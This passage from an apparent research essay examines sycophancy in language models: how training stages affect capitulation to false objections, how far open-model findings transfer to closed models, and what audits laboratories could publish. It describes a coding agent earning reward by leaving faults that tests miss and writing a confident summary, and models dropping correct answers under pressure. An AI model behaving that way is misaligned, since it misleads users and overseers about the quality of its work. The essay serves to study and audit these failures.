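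Incomplete automatic checks are another reason to expect a gap at this stage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two easy tests, wrong programs became more convincing. A model can make more mistakes on a long task, and an automatic check may cover only part of it. If a coding agent leaves a subtle fault that the tests miss and writes a confident summary, the reward will favour both the code and the summary. None of the open studies tests whether this happens over long tasks.

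Agentic settings can matter after training as well. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agentic scaffolding makes models more sycophantic. Its stricter measure is the share of all cases in which a model first judged correctly and then reversed after a false objection. This equals the model's initial accuracy multiplied by the rate at which it drops correct answers. A model that is right 50% of the time and drops 40% of those answers scores 0.20. One that is right 90% of the time and drops 30% scores 0.27, although it is harder to sway. When comparing small open models with frontier ones, researchers need to divide this score by initial accuracy.

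### What may carry over

The measuring method is the most likely to transfer. A laboratory can ask the same questions at every checkpoint, verify the answers and measure how many wrong ones people accept, whatever the model's size or type of training. It would need harder questions for a stronger model, and it would have to test the assistant both with and without its usual reasoning, system prompt and memory.

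The mechanisms partly carry over to closed models. Optimising against the scores of a human or model judge will tend to amplify whatever those scores favour, and both the Claude 2 experiments and OpenAI's explanation of its update are consistent with this. The influence of a particular pair of teacher models is narrower. It should matter wherever a developer trains on the contrast between a strong model's responses and a weak model's, but OpenAI does not mention such pairs in its posts.

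The stage at which a gap opens is much less certain. The open studies suggest looking for capitulation after pretraining, but their results differ on which later stage matters most. DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to give in to an unsupported objection and Tülu 3 less likely, so the developer of a closed model can't infer from either one whether its own preference training increases or reduces capitulation.

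The size of the gap should not carry over to closed frontier models. The gap turns negative once a model makes few errors, even if raters are just as easy to fool. A frontier model could therefore have a small or negative gap and still make errors that fool most people who see them.

Closed models are also unlikely to give in on the same questions as open ones. Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant share a base model but have largely different weak points, so there is little reason to expect Olmo 3's list to fit a model with different pretraining. Auditors of closed models can instead sample a model's answers repeatedly without pressure and concentrate on the questions where its answers vary, since Huang and Zhang found much larger effects there. This will miss some cases, because the models most affected by opinions also gave way on questions where all 21 samples agreed.

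### Testing transfer on open families

Researchers can test how well findings transfer without access to a closed model, by predicting one open family's results from those of the others. The scores that Yang and colleagues published for SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 allow a crude version. For each of their three sycophancy tests, we can predict the change in one family from the average change in the other two, and compare that with predicting no change. The table shows the average error over the nine predictions, in points.

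| Training step | Error when predicting from the other two families | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 5.3 | 19.2 |
| SFT to preference stage | 4.6 | 3.5 |

At the SFT step, results from two families helped predict the third, even though all three have different base models. The test itself may explain part of this success, because every base model received a different prompt format from its SFT version. At the preference stage, predictions based on the other two families were worse than predictions made without them. Three families are too few to settle the matter, but the calculation suggests that a result from one preference stage should not be applied to another without checking how the preference data were made.

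A better version would use more families, with the predictions written down before anyone tests the left-out family. Each prediction should include the direction and approximate size of the change at each stage, and the questions on which the released model will give in most. Before training a new student, researchers could also predict its capitulation rate from its teachers' rates, using the relationship that Blank and colleagues found. If the prediction fails for a new family, the relationship is probably specific to the models used to find it.

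Researchers could test whether findings hold at larger scale by measuring the smaller K2 Horizon models, registering predictions for the largest, and then testing it. If those predictions are more accurate than simply assuming that the largest model will behave like its own base model, results from small models would become somewhat more credible as a guide to larger models with similar training. But Huang and Cai could not observe all of the family's final training stage, because the public checkpoints leave part of it out. IFM would have to publish the missing checkpoints before anyone could test predictions about that stage.

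Even a successful prediction for the 375-billion-parameter model would leave the other differences untested. Researchers could test the effect of human approval by adding a stage trained on users' ratings to an open model, and the effect of agentic training by extending the model's reinforcement learning to long tasks with tools. They could rate the model's answers before and after each addition.

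### What laboratories could publish

Developers of closed models could settle much of this question without releasing any weights. For each major training stage, they could report correctness, the approval rate for correct answers and the false positive rate on a fixed set of questions, along with the number of raters and how much time each rater had. They should also report the false positive rate separately for the questions that every checkpoint got wrong.

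OpenAI could get some of the same information from an A/B test by sampling prompts with verifiable answers, checking the responses, and comparing how often users gave a thumbs-up to wrong answers from the old and new models. Detecting a rise in this false positive rate from 41% to 51% takes about 390 rated wrong answers per model. If each model is right 90% of the time, that means about 3,900 rated responses to checkable questions per model, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so paid raters should also judge a random sample of the same responses as a check.

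Laboratories could also publish how each reward signal scores responses that agree with a user's false belief compared with responses that correct it. Shapira and colleagues have already done this for public reward models. When an update combines several signals, the comparison needs to use their weighted total, since a company could approve each change separately and still produce a reward that favours agreement. Running the comparison before training takes few resources, and it would have directly tested OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

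Outside auditors could supply the questions and keep them secret until the laboratory has run every checkpoint, which would prevent training on the test. The laboratory could return the responses with the stage labels hidden, and the auditors could collect the human ratings themselves. The laboratory would need to keep the saved weights available internally until the audit ends, including the versions from before and after any update it later withdraws.
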